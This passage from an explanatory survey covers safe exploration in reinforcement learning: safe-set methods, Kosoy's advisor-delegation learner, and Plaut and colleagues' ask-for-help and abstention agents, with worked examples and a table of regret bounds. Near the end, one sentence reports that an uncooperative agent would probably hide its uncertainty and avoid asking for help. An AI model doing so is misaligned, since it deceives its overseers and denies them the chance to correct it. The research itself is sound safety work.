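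Caution thus helps exploration here, because a stuck rover sees nothing new. These results depend on the belief being reasonable. If the satellite data behind it missed a steep slope, the calculated chance of return could be wrong. Risks can also add up, because the algorithm treats the rover's current position as home each time it applies the constraint before a step. Home therefore moves with the agent, as the benchmark V*(sₜ) does. If each of 35 moves in a row has a 2% chance of cutting off the way back to the previous position, the chance that every link remains open is only about 49%.

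Recent work on safe exploration also assumes that the learner already knows something to be safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives each state a safety score and requires the learner to stay above a threshold. The learner starts in a set of safe states, and the scores of any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. If L is 2 and a state's score is at least 3 above the threshold, every state within a distance of 1.5 is also safe. The learner can extend its safe set this way, and with probability at least 1−δ it stays above the threshold at every step. If the true value of L were 4, a state that the learner had certified using L = 2 could be 3 below the threshold.

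*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe states. As long as the learner's estimates of the dynamics hold, the learner can follow one of these policies in every episode.

### Delegating to an advisor

The learners above need some knowledge of which untried actions are safe. In Kosoy's approach, an advisor supplies this knowledge during the run. At any step, the learner can delegate its action to the advisor and observe both the advisor's action and its result.

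This measure compares the learner with the optimal policy from the starting state, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap. The theorem limits the possible worlds to a finite list of hypotheses, each consisting of an MDP and a description of how the advisor behaves in it. It also assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in every state, the advisor has at least some minimum probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

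The Home example shows how this helps. Suppose the learner gives Worlds 1 and 2 equal probability. In World 1 the advisor always plays a. In World 2 it plays b 10% of the time and a the rest of the time, which is safe because a only delays the move to Summit. While World 1 remains possible, the learner will not play b itself, because the advisor never plays b in that world. To act as if it were in World 2, the learner delegates to the advisor. If the advisor plays b, the learner arrives at Summit. If the advisor plays a 44 times in a row, the probability of World 2 drops below 1%, and the learner can discard World 2 and stay at Home.

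The learner gets information about b without anybody falling into Pit, which an agent on its own cannot do. It would learn nothing by playing a itself, but the advisor's choice of a is evidence because the advisor would sometimes choose differently in World 2.

Kosoy's algorithm repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the optimal policy for it. It drops hypotheses that have become improbable. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

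Both conditions on the advisor matter. An advisor who entered Pit once in 1,000 delegations would have about a 4% chance of entering it during 44 delegations. An advisor in World 2 who never played b would keep the learner safe but teach it to stay at Home. The learner also loses its guarantee if the true world is missing from its list of hypotheses. A longer list loosens the bounds, which grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, a factor of 1,000 for 100 hypotheses.

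### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of worlds is hard to justify outside simple examples. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces it with a notion of similarity. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability of surviving the run minus the agent's.

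The mentor need not be optimal, but an action the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as good in similar ones. Copying the mentor's action from another input can make the result worse by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. The paper calls this assumption local generalization.

This assumption is not enough. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a mentor who never fails. For example, suppose L is 1 and the agent may ask for help 1,000 times in a million steps. The inputs fall into 30,000 sections, each with its own correct action, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 120,000. The agent has no information about more than 96% of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each mistake carries little risk, but the agent makes so many that its chance of survival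 is about 2%.

Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn when there are no catastrophes. The agent then runs an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks the mentor whenever the algorithm proposes an action that the mentor has never taken on a similar input. The algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking limits how bad each one is.

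An agent can avoid every trap and still collect little reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the 2025 follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell, extends the method to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent starts with no experience at Home, so it asks the mentor what to do. If the mentor plays a, the agent can play a there without asking after that. When its learning algorithm proposes b, the agent asks again because it has never seen the mentor play b, so it enters Pit only if the mentor does.

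In this paper, regret is the difference between the total rewards that the mentor and the agent collect when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. The proof splits regret into two parts. Action-based regret is the reward lost because the agent acts differently from the mentor in the states the agent visits, and state-based regret is the reward lost because the mentor would have been in better states.

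If the mentor always plays a and the agent plays b first, the agent's action-based regret is 0.8 on the first step and 0 afterwards. Its state-based regret is 0.8 on every later step, because the mentor collects 0.8 at Home but would collect nothing in Pit. Measures based on the current state can capture the action-based regret but omit the state-based regret, and most of the proof is spent limiting the latter.

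The table compares the three results, leaving out constants and logarithms. In it, n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The last column assumes n = 1 and a run of a million steps or, for Kosoy's result, a horizon 1/(1−γ) of a million.

| Result | Compared with | Requests for help | Bound on regret | Requests in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Optimal policy from the start | (1/(1−γ))^(1/4) | (1/(1−γ))^(3/4) in reward | 32 |
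| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Mentor's chance of survival | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^(−1/(2n+1)) in probability | 100,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Mentor's total reward from the start | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in reward | 32,000 |

Kosoy's learner can do better than its advisor because it can learn from an advisor that takes optimal actions only occasionally. The other two agents aim only to match their mentor. If the mentor always stays at Home, such an agent has no regret in World 2 even though it never reaches Summit. It also has no regret if it follows the mentor into Pit.

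With ten dimensions instead of one, the 2025 agent may ask for help about 530,000 times in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than linear when the number of dimensions is large, and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs to measure distances between states perfectly, or it may not detect that a situation is unfamiliar.

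Experiments suggest this is a serious requirement. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes agents that learn a video game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end. When the researchers move the coin, the agents run past it to the wall. They could ask for help when the scene looks unfamiliar, but several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. Moving the coin changes the image only slightly, even though it changes what the agents should do.

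Plaut also considers an uncooperative agent, and concedes that it would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. The theorems do not cover this case because they describe algorithms that ask whenever their rule requires it.

### Caution without a helper

A mentor may be unavailable or may answer too late. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut and Liaw instead give the agent a safe way to do nothing. At each step, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing can bring a reward of at most 1 but an arbitrarily large loss. The agent never asks for help, and they compare it with an agent that always makes the better of these two choices.

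The agent knows one input where committing is beneficial, and the reward changes at a limited rate with distance from that input. If that rate is 2, committing at a distance of 1 can lose at most 2. The agent can therefore explore nearby inputs with limited losses and abstain on distant ones. For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, its average regret per step shrinks to zero, although the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

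No algorithm can guarantee low regret if every input is far from the familiar one. Plaut and Liaw compare a world where committing always gives a reward of 1 with one where committing leads to a loss that grows with the input's distance from the familiar one. Abstaining does not reveal which world the agent is in, so the agent must either risk the loss or give up the reward.

This model also assumes that the agent's choices do not affect which inputs come next, so a catastrophe is a huge loss on one step rather than a trap that the agent cannot leave. It also requires abstaining to be safe every time. A robot helicopter on the ground can abstain by staying there, but it has no such option once it is in the air.
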